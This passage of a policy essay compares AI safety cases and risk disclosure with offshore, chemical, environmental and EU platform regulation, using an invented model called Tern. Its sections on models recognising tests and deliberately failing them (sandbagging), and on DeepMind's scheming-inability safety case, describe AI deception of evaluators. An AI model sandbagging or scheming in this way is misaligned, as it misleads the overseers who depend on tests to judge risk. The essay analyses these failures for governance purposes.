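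They also simulated the sudden appearance of a method that defeats all the safeguards. With their illustrative figures, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers needed time to make use of the model's help. A company that reacted within a month would be fast enough. But a more capable model might let an attacker finish in days, and then a month would be too slow. So the argument from safeguards also gets weaker as models improve, though later than the argument from inability.

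### Models that recognise tests

All this evidence depends on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. But a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and more tests of the same kind won't solve this problem.

Suppose the company thinks, before testing, that there is an even chance that its model can guide a novice through an attack. A model without the ability always fails the tests, while a model with it fails 5% of the time because the testers prompt it badly. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 50% to

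0.05 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 5%

Now add a 20% chance that a capable model would recognise the tests and fail them on purpose. It then fails 24% of the time in all (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05), and the chance that it has the ability after a failure is

0.24 / (1 + 0.24) ≈ 19%

Even perfect prompting would only lower this to about 17%, because the possibility of deliberate failure remains.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be able to hide an ability during tests. They also thought that training a model on worked solutions would expose a hidden ability, unless models suddenly became much more capable. The 2025 misuse example similarly assumes that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that its models may recognise tests without anyone noticing, so a company can no longer copy these assumptions from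 the templates and has to support them with evidence about its current model.

The problem is smaller for the risk of misuse than for the risk that a model pursues its own aims, because a model has no obvious reason to want strangers to carry out biological attacks. But a model that deliberately failed an ability test to avoid restrictions might later answer anyone who asked how to carry one out.

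### An outside review of a published case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. The company claimed that a misaligned model could do so only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined that argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks Google had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. Google had not ruled out sandbagging.

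The reviewers also disputed the assumption behind Google's tests, which was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. They pointed to two cases in which nobody had needed to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its staff installed faulty code. A model with permission to change important software might not need stealth either, in which case Google's tests measured the wrong ability.

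Google listed some weaknesses in its argument, but it didn't estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable. It also didn't define severe harm, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini. They still praised Google for publishing an unusually explicit argument and considered its gaps typical of the field.

### Whether anyone can show that the risk is acceptable

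Some critics think that developers understand their models too poorly to make such a finding at all. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes this argument. It is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, though the three write for themselves and not for the whole institute. The paper reviews five company frameworks, the latest from March 2025. Companies have since rewritten several of them, but the paper's main objections still apply to the evidence.

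Critics argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, so companies are wrong to treat a score as the most their model can do. They also argue that a list of known dangers is not an estimate of total risk. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that no danger outside its tests was substantial, yet left out highly persuasive models because it didn't understand them well enough. Another argument is that attackers look for whatever gap remains, so a defence that covers 99% of possible routes might stop only 1% of attacks.

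Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and to publish the figure even if it is partly a guess. They expect that honest figures would show that the companies should stop. Goemans and colleagues, by contrast, avoided numbers so as not to overstate their certainty. Publishing a range would partly address both concerns. If a company wrote that the yearly risk lay between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, readers would see both how uncertain the estimate was and that its upper end was a hundred times the limit.

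In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues drew on safety-critical engineering to argue that developers can build a better safety case by collecting evidence throughout a model's life. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced its dangers at each stage of design, and that the final tests are only part of the case for its safety. For biological weapons, they suggest first addressing what the training data contains, then training the model to refuse, then adding another method to catch what remains. The developer would record each step and who accepted the remaining risk.

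This would strengthen the company's case, because it would no longer depend on one filter and one set of tests. If three layers each stopped 90% of attempts and failed independently, only 1 attempt in 1,000 would get through all three. But a single trick may defeat several layers, especially if they all depend on the same model's judgement. Engineers also know far more about why an engine doesn't break than anyone knows about why a model refuses a request. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's numerical methods may not transfer, and their own example is an outline they haven't applied to a real model.

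Supporters of safety cases reply that an explicit argument at least makes its weak points visible. According to Buhl and colleagues, it helps reviewers find gaps and see which conclusions change when a safeguard fails. The review of Google's case supports this, because readers would have had no stated theory to check against the CrowdStrike outage if Google had published only test scores.

Critics of safety cases in other industries argue that a well-structured document can make people feel safe even when its reasoning is poor. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues propose that a separate team write an opposing "risk case", an idea related to one from the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod aircraft. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities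 considered risk cases and rejected them.

AI-written documents make the problem worse. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that safety cases once showed that their writers understood the system, but AI can now produce a coherent one that nobody understands. They propose testing whether the person who approves a release can explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and identify gaps in their own understanding. They have designed such tests but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

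### Two responses to weak evidence

The evidence for the invented model might well leave a range like the one above, from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 a year. The company then couldn't show that it meets a limit of 1 in 100,000, even if it does.

One response is not to release the model, because a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. If the true risk is near the bottom of the range, the public loses a useful model for little gain in safety. The other response is to stop requiring the finding and let the company release the model once it has published its tests and safeguards. If the true risk is near the top of the range, the public bears a hundred times the risk that the limit allows. The evidence is equally weak in both cases, so the choice depends on which mistake would be worse and who should bear the uncertainty.

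A company that accepts the first response can still narrow its claim until the evidence supports it. If limiting access to vetted laboratories cuts attempts from 100,000 a year to 100, the bound from 300 tests allows up to one success a year instead of 1,000. The company would need evidence that the vetting works, but that may be easier to get than 300,000 more tests.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could also require developers to submit safety cases without having any power to restrict deployment. A company whose evidence is too weak to show that the risk is acceptable could then truthfully say so and report how far short the evidence falls.

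## What the two standards have produced in other regulated fields

A regulator has to reach a conclusion about the danger before a company can operate an offshore oil platform in Britain or make a new chemical in the United States. US federal agencies planning a dam or a road have to study the harm it may do, but they may build it even if the study finds harm. The largest online platforms in the European Union must report their risks and take steps to reduce them, and they keep operating in the meantime.

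| Field | Finding required | Who checks | Without the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offshore oil and gas | Major accident risks are as low as reasonably practicable | The regulator, in advance | The platform may not operate |
| New chemicals in the US | Whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk | The regulator makes the finding itself | Nobody may make the chemical |
| US federal projects | None on acceptability | Courts, if somebody sues | Not applicable: a completed study is enough |
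| Large online platforms in the EU | None on acceptability, though mitigation must be reasonable and effective | Yearly auditors and the European Commission | Not applicable: the platform keeps operating |

### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On July 6, 1988, gas condensate leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and the explosions and fire that followed killed 167 people. Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that their findings contrasted sharply with the evidence at the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen. According to The Press and Journal, Cullen found that the platform's managers had never systematically identified its hazards and had "merely relied on a qualitative opinion", despite reports that a major fire would be almost impossible to fight.

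Until then, the Department of Energy had regulated offshore safety through detailed rules. Operators had little reason to work out how their own platforms might catch fire, because following the rules was enough. Cullen recommended that each operator instead write a safety case showing that it managed safety adequately and had made the risk from major accidents as low as reasonably practicable. This became law in 1992. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, took over, and from the end of November 1995 no installation could legally operate without a safety case that HSE had accepted. An operator that makes a material change must get the revised case accepted before the change takes effect, according to Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*. The body that accepts these cases is now called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

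The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) raised problems with operators before accepting their safety cases. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) records that by March 1995 HSE had sent operators 13 notes about problems they had to solve before acceptance and 575 about problems that might prevent it. In a sample of these notes, almost 45% concerned engineering and another 40% hazard analysis. Operators responded with changes such as installing new equipment and protecting escape routes better against fire. HSE thought its reviews might have done as much good indirectly, because companies that expected hard questions had a reason to find the faults first.

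Thirteen of the safety cases included enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths on those installations fell about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction. The companies calculated these numbers with their own risk models and assumed that they would finish the work. HSE warned that the safety case rules were probably not the only cause, since other laws and commercial pressures were also changing the industry.

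The rules had cost the industry about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. HSE expected benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents, but companies could quantify very little of this by 1995. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said the requirement made them more confident about how their employer handled risks, but nearly a quarter believed a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company. Managers complained about paperwork, and many companies had hired outside contractors to do the numerical risk analysis because they lacked the staff or expertise.

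Later accident records are less conclusive than the industry's reputation suggests. Disasters like Piper Alpha are too rare to show a trend, so Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, studied leaks of oil and gas, which can cause such disasters. They estimated that leaks fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the number of installations and for their age, type, location and water depth. Over 16 years that compounds to

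1 − 0.968¹⁶ ≈ 41%

But the trend was no longer statistically significant once they added the oil price to the calculation. Their year-by-year estimates also don't fit the simple explanation that the safety case rules reduced leaks. The rate stayed within 8% of its 1995 level until 2004, then fell to 42% below that level by 2008, more than a decade after the rules took effect. The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 rate, but it looks like an anomaly because the raw counts of serious leaks were falling. The analysis starts in 1995, so it can't compare leaks before and after the reform.

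The industry also ran its own campaigns to reduce leaks. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* describes one that began in 2010 with the goal of halving leaks by March 2013 and cut them by 48%. Safety cases may have made such campaigns easier by showing operators which equipment mattered most, but the leak data can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of the campaigns.

The offshore reform is therefore good evidence that a regulator with the power to withhold permission can find and correct faults before a platform operates. It is weaker evidence about identification standards, because the old system relied on equipment rules and inspections and didn't require a full account of the hazards. Piper Alpha's managers had not identified their hazards properly, so a duty only to identify them might also have helped.

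### Nimrod: a safety case that assumed its conclusion

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was a paper exercise. Its writers assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for about 30 years, and they used the document to record that belief when they should have tested it. Haddon-Cave found that careful work would have exposed the fire hazard and prevented the crash.

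The Nimrod safety case had the features people usually ask for: an explicit argument, a customer with the power to reject it, and an outside adviser's endorsement. None of these helped, because the manufacturer, the ministry and the adviser all expected to find that the aircraft was safe. HSE's offshore staff, by contrast, raised hundreds of objections in under two years. A developer whose earlier models have caused no catastrophe could easily make the same mistake as the Nimrod team, especially if it justifies each new model mainly by comparing it with the previous one.

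The Nimrod aircraft would have had the same fault without a safety case, so its example doesn't show that safety cases do more harm than good. But the accepted safety case gave the ministry a reason to stop looking for the fault, and a plain list of unresolved hazards might not have.

### New chemicals in the United States

US law requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical. Until June 2016, the company could go ahead if the EPA did not act within the review period, which is normally 90 days. Congress then reversed this default. The EPA must now make a formal finding on whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk to health or the environment before anyone may manufacture it.

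The EPA can't consider costs in this finding, unlike a court applying the ordinary negligence test. If the agency has too little information to judge the chemical, it must restrict the chemical. Lack of evidence therefore counts against the manufacturer, as in a safety case. But the manufacturer doesn't have to argue that the chemical is safe, because it only supplies information and the agency's staff do the analysis.

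That analysis has taken much longer than Congress intended. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit in fewer than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The chemical industry's trade group has complained of reviews lasting a year or longer, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*.

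A small shortage of staff can cause delays of this length. Suppose companies submit 12 chemicals a month and an agency can review 10. The backlog grows by two a month and reaches 120 after five years, when a newly submitted chemical has to wait a year for review. To shorten the queue, the agency would have to review more than 12 a month.

Officials disagree about how far staffing explains the EPA's delays. The agency blamed a lack of people and money, and its inspector general also found too few staff for timely reviews. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reported that in January 2025 GAO put more weight on management and criticized the EPA for having no standard review process. GAO thought systematic performance tracking would help the agency finish on time.

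Industry groups told GAO that the delays encourage manufacturers to launch new chemicals abroad first, and HSToday relays the example of a company that developed a technology in the United States but decided to sell it in Europe. These accounts come from businesses that want faster reviews, so they don't show how often companies do this.

Missed deadlines also don't measure whether the reform achieved its purpose of keeping dangerous chemicals off the market. A late review delays harmful chemicals as much as useful ones, including new chemicals that would replace something worse. A slow agency left the public exposed to unassessed chemicals under the old law, whereas under the new one it makes companies and their customers wait. Illnesses caused under the old law by chemicals that the EPA never assessed are much harder to count than late reviews.

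An AI regulator that had to make its own finding on every frontier model would need staff who could keep up with the developers. It would probably receive far fewer applications than the EPA, since few companies build frontier models. But each would be harder to assess, and a late answer would matter more. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after it began releasing Astra. A 90-day review of Astra, even if it finished on time, would have ended long after the company was ready to test the next model.

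### Federal projects: a duty to study the harm

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), passed in 1969, is almost purely an identification standard. Before a federal agency acts, it must analyse the environmental effects and consult the public, but the law doesn't require it to reach a particular decision.

The Supreme Court made this explicit in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Court held that the Forest Service had to discuss ways to limit the damage but didn't need a complete plan for doing so. Once it had studied the effects, the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway to carry oil out of Utah, the Court also told judges to defer to agencies on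 how much to study. The agency did not have to examine the separate drilling and refining projects that the railway might encourage.

A developer under California's SB 53 is in much the same position as these agencies.

Some evidence suggests that the duty changes decisions even though the law has no rule about outcomes. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (2025) found that public comments led to substantive changes in the decision in 62% of 108 full environmental reviews over 22 years. But a substantive change doesn't necessarily make a project acceptable. For example, an agency might move a road away from a wetland and still build it through a forest.

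Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) suggests that a duty to study can affect an agency's decisions by changing whom it hires. An agency that builds dams may employ mostly civil engineers, who care about building dams. If the law makes it study the effect on fish, it has to hire fisheries scientists, who bring different priorities. Legal Planet cites a scholar who found that environmental review had changed outcomes in this way at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. A law that required AI developers to assess biological risks could have a similar effect if they hired biologists for the work and included them in release decisions.

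NEPA reviews have two features that make disclosure more effective and that SB 53 lacks. An agency publishes a draft of the full review and takes comments before it decides, whereas a California developer can publish its summary on the day of release. Private groups can also sue an agency over a poor review, while only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The 62% figure therefore can't be applied to a law under which outsiders first see the report after the decision has been made.

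Lawsuits over NEPA decisions are rare overall but common for large transport and energy projects. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race) finds that only about one decision in 450 leads to litigation. Most NEPA decisions are minor, though. *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (Ruple, Pleune and Heiny) puts the total at about 50,000 a year, of which just 1% involve a full environmental impact statement. Among large transport and energy projects that needed a full statement and completed their reviews between 2010 and 2018, 28% faced a lawsuit before construction.

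The threat of a lawsuit also makes the reviews longer. Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent more time preparing a statement were less likely to face a challenge, which gives cautious agencies a reason to spend longer on each one. According to the White House, full statements have averaged more than 600 pages and taken about four and a half years. Some agencies have written reports mainly to withstand lawsuits, and some have consulted the public only after effectively making their decision.

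An identification standard can thus be slower than an acceptability standard. Even the chemical industry's complaint about the EPA was that reviews took a year or longer. How long a company waits depends more on who can challenge the report and how much staff the reviewer has than on whether somebody must judge the risk acceptable.

After half a century, it is still uncertain whether NEPA has protected the environment, because nobody can observe what the same agencies would have built without it. *Effectiveness in NEPA decision making* notes that understanding of what the law has achieved remains limited, despite many thousands of reviews.

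### Risk reports from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest existing parallel to AI risk reports. Its strictest rules require platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their "systemic risks" each year, such as illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. The companies must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks, but they don't have to find that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside auditor checks their compliance, and the companies publish the results.

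Many of the reports rate each risk before and after mitigation, but the ratings are hard to use. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) examines Meta's report on Facebook, which put child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before mitigation, hate speech at tier 4, and copyright and similar infringements at tier 2. After mitigation, Meta rated all three at tier 2. These ratings don't show how much abuse material remains on Facebook or whether Meta thinks that amount is tolerable.

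Readers also can't compare the ratings between companies. Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google uses no scale. Pinterest described its remaining risk from illegal content as "low", which may be better or worse than Facebook's tier 2.

Sullivan (2025), in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*, points out that X's 2023 report still rated the risks to elections and from terrorist content as "high" after mitigation. X kept operating under the DSA, whereas an acceptability standard would have required it to add safeguards or explain why a high risk was acceptable. The European Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023, and Sullivan thinks the high ratings may have contributed to that decision. If so, other platforms have a reason to rate their own risks lower.

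The Commission's first preliminary findings against X, in July 2024, were about verified accounts, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. Sullivan suggests that the Commission preferred matters it could verify objectively to arguments about whether X had done enough to reduce a risk. A regulator without a fixed criterion would likewise find it much harder to prove that an AI company's safeguards are inadequate than that its report is missing.

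Auditors also had no criteria from the Commission for judging a risk assessment, so the audited company often had to spell out what the law required of it. Wikipedia's auditor wrote that its conclusion on mitigation might have been negative if the Commission had settled how to conduct such audits. Most auditors, though not X's, declined to give an opinion where the Commission was already investigating a platform's risk assessment, so readers learned least about those platforms. Illinois's yearly audits of AI developers will have a similar weakness.

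The published measures are often impossible to evaluate. TikTok listed tools for managing screen time among its protections for minors, but a lawsuit alleges that the company's internal documents showed the main tool had little effect on how long teenagers used the app. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) cites this example and another from X. X acknowledged in its report that heavy use of social media may increase the risk of depression and self-harm, but it responded with a policy against posts that encourage self-harm, which does not address heavy use.

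A company can also weaken or remove a measure after citing it in a report. X cited its blocking feature as a protection against gender-based violence, then changed it in 2024 so that blocked accounts could still see a user's public posts. Meta described its strong policies against the abuse of women, then loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025. Meta also sent the Commission a risk assessment of its plan to replace fact-checkers with notes written by users, as the DSA requires before a change with a critical impact on systemic risks. Meta did not have to show that the risk after the change would be acceptable.

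A second round of reports came out in November 2025. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress in how platforms handled risks to elections and public debate, although critics had expected the reports to improve with practice. The platforms still listed many safeguards without baseline figures or measures of success. The groups rated Meta "very weak" on whether outsiders could assess its mitigation, and Google and LinkedIn "weak". EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, which looked at fundamental rights, found some progress, but also found that reports of over 100 pages lacked the detail needed to understand the platforms' decisions.

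These reviewers are campaigners who want stricter regulation, but Sullivan, who directs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, also calls for clearer guidance. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found the same lack of data and methods in the first round. Regulators have not fixed this. Their first joint overview listed the platforms' measures without judging whether they worked. An EU announcement, reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, left further detail on best practices to later editions, when more data would be available.

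The reports have still revealed things that users and researchers could not easily have learned. Google acknowledged in its report that YouTube's design may encourage addictive behaviour in children, and described switching off autoplay for supervised accounts. Sullivan values the plain explanations of how each product works. The public can also hold a company to a published promise, as the complaints about X and Meta show. However, the DSA groups could only ask for the abandoned measures to be restored.

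Some of the other problems could be fixed without an acceptability standard. *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) describes early confusion over when platforms had to publish, what they could redact and which format to use. A regulator could settle these questions, and also require a common rating scale and evidence that each safeguard works, while letting platforms decide how much risk to accept.

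### How AI models differ

None of these four fields offers a clean test of one standard against the other, and AI models differ from all of them in ways that make both standards harder to apply.

Unlike an offshore platform, a general-purpose AI model has no fixed use. A platform stays in one place for years and does one job, so its operator can inspect it and list the fire hazards. An AI developer sells the same model to schools, hospitals and software companies, and a customer can connect it to new tools the next day. The developer can write a safety case only for the uses it has thought of. It can reduce the range of uses by limiting who has access or what the model may connect to, but those limits also make the product less valuable.

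AI also has little accident history. Operators in British waters reported 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012, which let researchers compare old platforms with new ones and deep water with shallow. No comparable record exists for AI models that help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of regulation. The offshore example suggests counting smaller failures that could lead to a disaster, such as successful attempts to get past a biological-weapon filter or cases of agents leaving their test environment. Researchers would need to know which model and safeguards were involved in each failure, and California's anonymized yearly summary won't include that information.

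Finally, models change quickly. Under the original offshore rules, operators resubmitted their safety cases every three years, and a platform changed little in between unless the operator rebuilt part of it. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period and change the current model's safeguards every few weeks. If it needed approval for each material change, as an offshore operator does, a slow regulator could delay improvements to the safeguards as well as new and riskier abilities. The rules could limit this delay by letting developers strengthen a safeguard immediately and requiring approval only for changes that could increase the risk. Someone would still have to decide which changes those were, which is hard when nobody notices that a setting has switched a safeguard off, as with Anthropic's biological-weapon filters.

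## One model under four rules, and the arguments for each standard

The same test results can lead to four different answers about whether a company may release a model, depending on which rule applies. The example here is a model called Tern. Both the model and its figures are invented.

Tern's developer gives novices a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon. With Tern's help, 12% succeed, compared with 5% without it. Hired testers then try to get forbidden help from the model, and its safeguards stop 98% of their attempts. Five experts also estimate the yearly chance that someone gets past the safeguards and uses Tern in an attack that kills 10,000 people. Their estimates are 1 in 200, 1 in 1,500, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, with a median of 1 in 2,000.

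These figures leave a lot of room for doubt. If the company tested 100 novices with Tern and 100 without, the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point improvement runs from about −1 to 15 points, so Tern might not help novices at all, or it might quadruple their success rate. An attacker who can make 35 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting past the safeguards. The highest expert estimate is 250 times the lowest.

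The company set a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year before it began testing. The middle estimate is half that limit. But the average of the five estimates is

(1/200 + 1/1,500 + 1/2,000 + 1/10,000 + 1/50,000) ÷ 5 ≈ 1 in 800

which is over the limit.

### How the four rules apply

Under California's SB 53, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by release day. In AGORA's copy of the law, a biological risk counts as catastrophic only if the model provides "expert-level assistance". A company lawyer might argue that Tern doesn't provide this, because 88% of novices still fail when using it, and that the summary can therefore omit the risk. If the company reports the risk, it can't publish only the estimate of 1 in 50,000, because that would probably be misleading. It may then release Tern, unless its California framework contains a limit that Tern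 exceeds.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, whether Tern passes depends on how the company combines the five estimates. If it uses the middle one, Tern passes unless the safety margin is large. If it uses the average, Tern fails, and the company must withhold it or improve the safeguards. Stopping 98.5% of attempts instead of 98% would bring the average just under the limit, if risk is proportional to the number of attempts that get through. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), calls for state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. The estimates are too far apart for the company to claim that exception.

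Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", so an attack that killed 10,000 people might not qualify. If it did, Anthropic would have to describe the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic could still release Tern while admitting that the model falls short of the company's recommendations for the industry. At least 200 employees would see the unredacted Risk Report, and staff could anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy.

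OpenAI would first decide whether Tern reaches its High threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. The interval runs from −1 to 15 points, so OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could reasonably decide either way. If Tern is High, OpenAI must find that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk before releasing it; otherwise, it needs no such finding. These rules come from the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

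| Rule | What the company must state | Whether it may release Tern | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summary of its assessments, their results and any outside evaluators' role | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it | The Attorney General, over a misleading statement or a broken framework; staff, as whistleblowers |
| EU Code of Practice | Why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin | Only if it judges the risk acceptable | The AI Office, probably after release |
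| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | The remaining risk, and whether and why the benefits justify it | Yes, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve | Staff; outside reviewers, if any; the board and the Trust, which must also approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' models |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Test results and reasons for release; for a High model, also information on safeguards | Yes if below High; otherwise only if it finds the safeguards sufficient | The Safety Advisory Group, which advises; the board, which can reverse the decision |

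Apart from Anthropic's Trust in some cases, nobody outside the company has to agree before Tern goes on sale.

### When an uncertain model is worth releasing

The company can make two mistakes. It can release a model whose risk is unacceptable, at a cost H to society, or it can delay one whose risk is acceptable, at a cost B in lost benefits. If p is the chance that the risk is unacceptable, releasing the model has an expected cost of p × H, and delaying it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Release is the better choice when p × H is smaller, which means when

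p < B / (B + H)

If H is 100 times B, the break-even point is 1/101, or about 1%. The company should then release Tern only if it is about 99% sure that the risk is acceptable.

Suppose each of the five experts is equally likely to be right. Only one puts the risk above the limit of 1 in 1,000, so p is 20%, and Tern fails by a wide margin. A single dissenter among the five is enough to block a release whenever H is more than four times B.

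A further test could change the answer. Say that a model with acceptable risk always passes this test. To bring p down from 20% to the break-even point, a model with unacceptable risk must have only a 4% chance of passing:

(0.20 × 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.04 + 0.80) = 1/101

Few tests of safeguards are that reliable, especially if the model may recognize them.

The ratio of 100 is only an illustration, and people can reasonably choose very different ones. If an unacceptable Tern has the highest estimated risk, 1 in 200 a year, and each life is worth $10 million, the expected loss H is $500 million a year. If Tern would also give its users $1 billion a year in benefits that existing models don't, a six-week delay costs about $115 million. H is then only 4.3 times B and the break-even point is about 19%, so releasing Tern at 20% is a close call. For H to reach 100 times B, the attack would have to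 kill about 230,000 people.

Many public disagreements about AI are about the sizes of these two quantities, H and B. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That position makes sense if H is so large that no realistic evidence could justify going ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. Both are reasons to set B higher. Another argument is that attackers would switch to a rival's model, which would make H lower because withholding Tern would prevent less harm.

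Other disagreements concern p. Amodei also believes it is possible to build AI safely, while some critics think companies overlook so many dangers that p should be far higher than any expert panel would estimate. Better tests can narrow these disagreements, but they can't settle how many deaths a benefit is worth.

### Who should have to prove it

The case for an acceptability standard begins with the developer's conflict of interest. A company that delays a model bears most of the cost itself, in lost sales and a smaller lead, but if the model causes a disaster, strangers bear most of the harm. Suppose the company expects to pay for only 3% of H, through lawsuits and lost customers. With H at 100 times B, it compares B with 3B and finds a break-even point of

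B / (B + 3B) = 25%

The company would therefore release Tern at 20%, although the break-even point for society is 1%. It can do this in good faith, by weighing only the losses it expects to bear itself. The company also holds the evidence. It can run more tests, retrain the model or give reviewers access, while an outsider who has to prove that Tern is dangerous can do none of these without the company's help.

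In a 2024 paper on "affirmative safety", Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator.

Placing the burden on developers amounts to a ban only if the regulator demands certainty. The usual objection is that a company can't prove a negative, but a regulator could set the threshold at 1% or 10%, depending on its view of H and B. A company that can't meet the threshold with an open release might meet it by limiting access.

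A better reply is that the developer doesn't hold all the evidence. It knows how well Tern's filters work, but an intelligence agency knows more about how many groups are trying to make biological weapons. If the five experts disagree mainly about the number of attackers, more testing by the company won't bring their estimates together. The government and the developer could divide the burden. The government would supply a range for the threat, and the developer would show that its model stays within the limit across that range.

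### Disclosure without a consequence

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that disclosure is a good first step but leaves the public exposed. It objects that SB 53 "contains no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way", even if a company discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale. This is slightly overstated, because a developer must keep the promises in its own framework, though it can promise little or change them later. The group also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying the law "does a little, not enough".

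Disclosure works best when readers can avoid the danger. Someone who reads that a food contains nuts can choose not to eat it. But the 10,000 people who might die in an attack planned with Tern can't lower their risk by refusing to use it. They depend on others, such as a legislature, an insurer or the company itself, to act on the information.

Supporters of disclosure reply that it helps those others to act. A government that learns what Tern can do could stockpile medicines or tighten controls on laboratory supplies. According to SB 53's findings, a more transparent body of evidence also lets policymakers align companies' incentives with protecting consumers. On this view, legislators should gather comparable reports first and set limits once they know which limits are sensible. But SB 53 doesn't specify which tests developers should run or how to express the results, so the reports may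 never become comparable.

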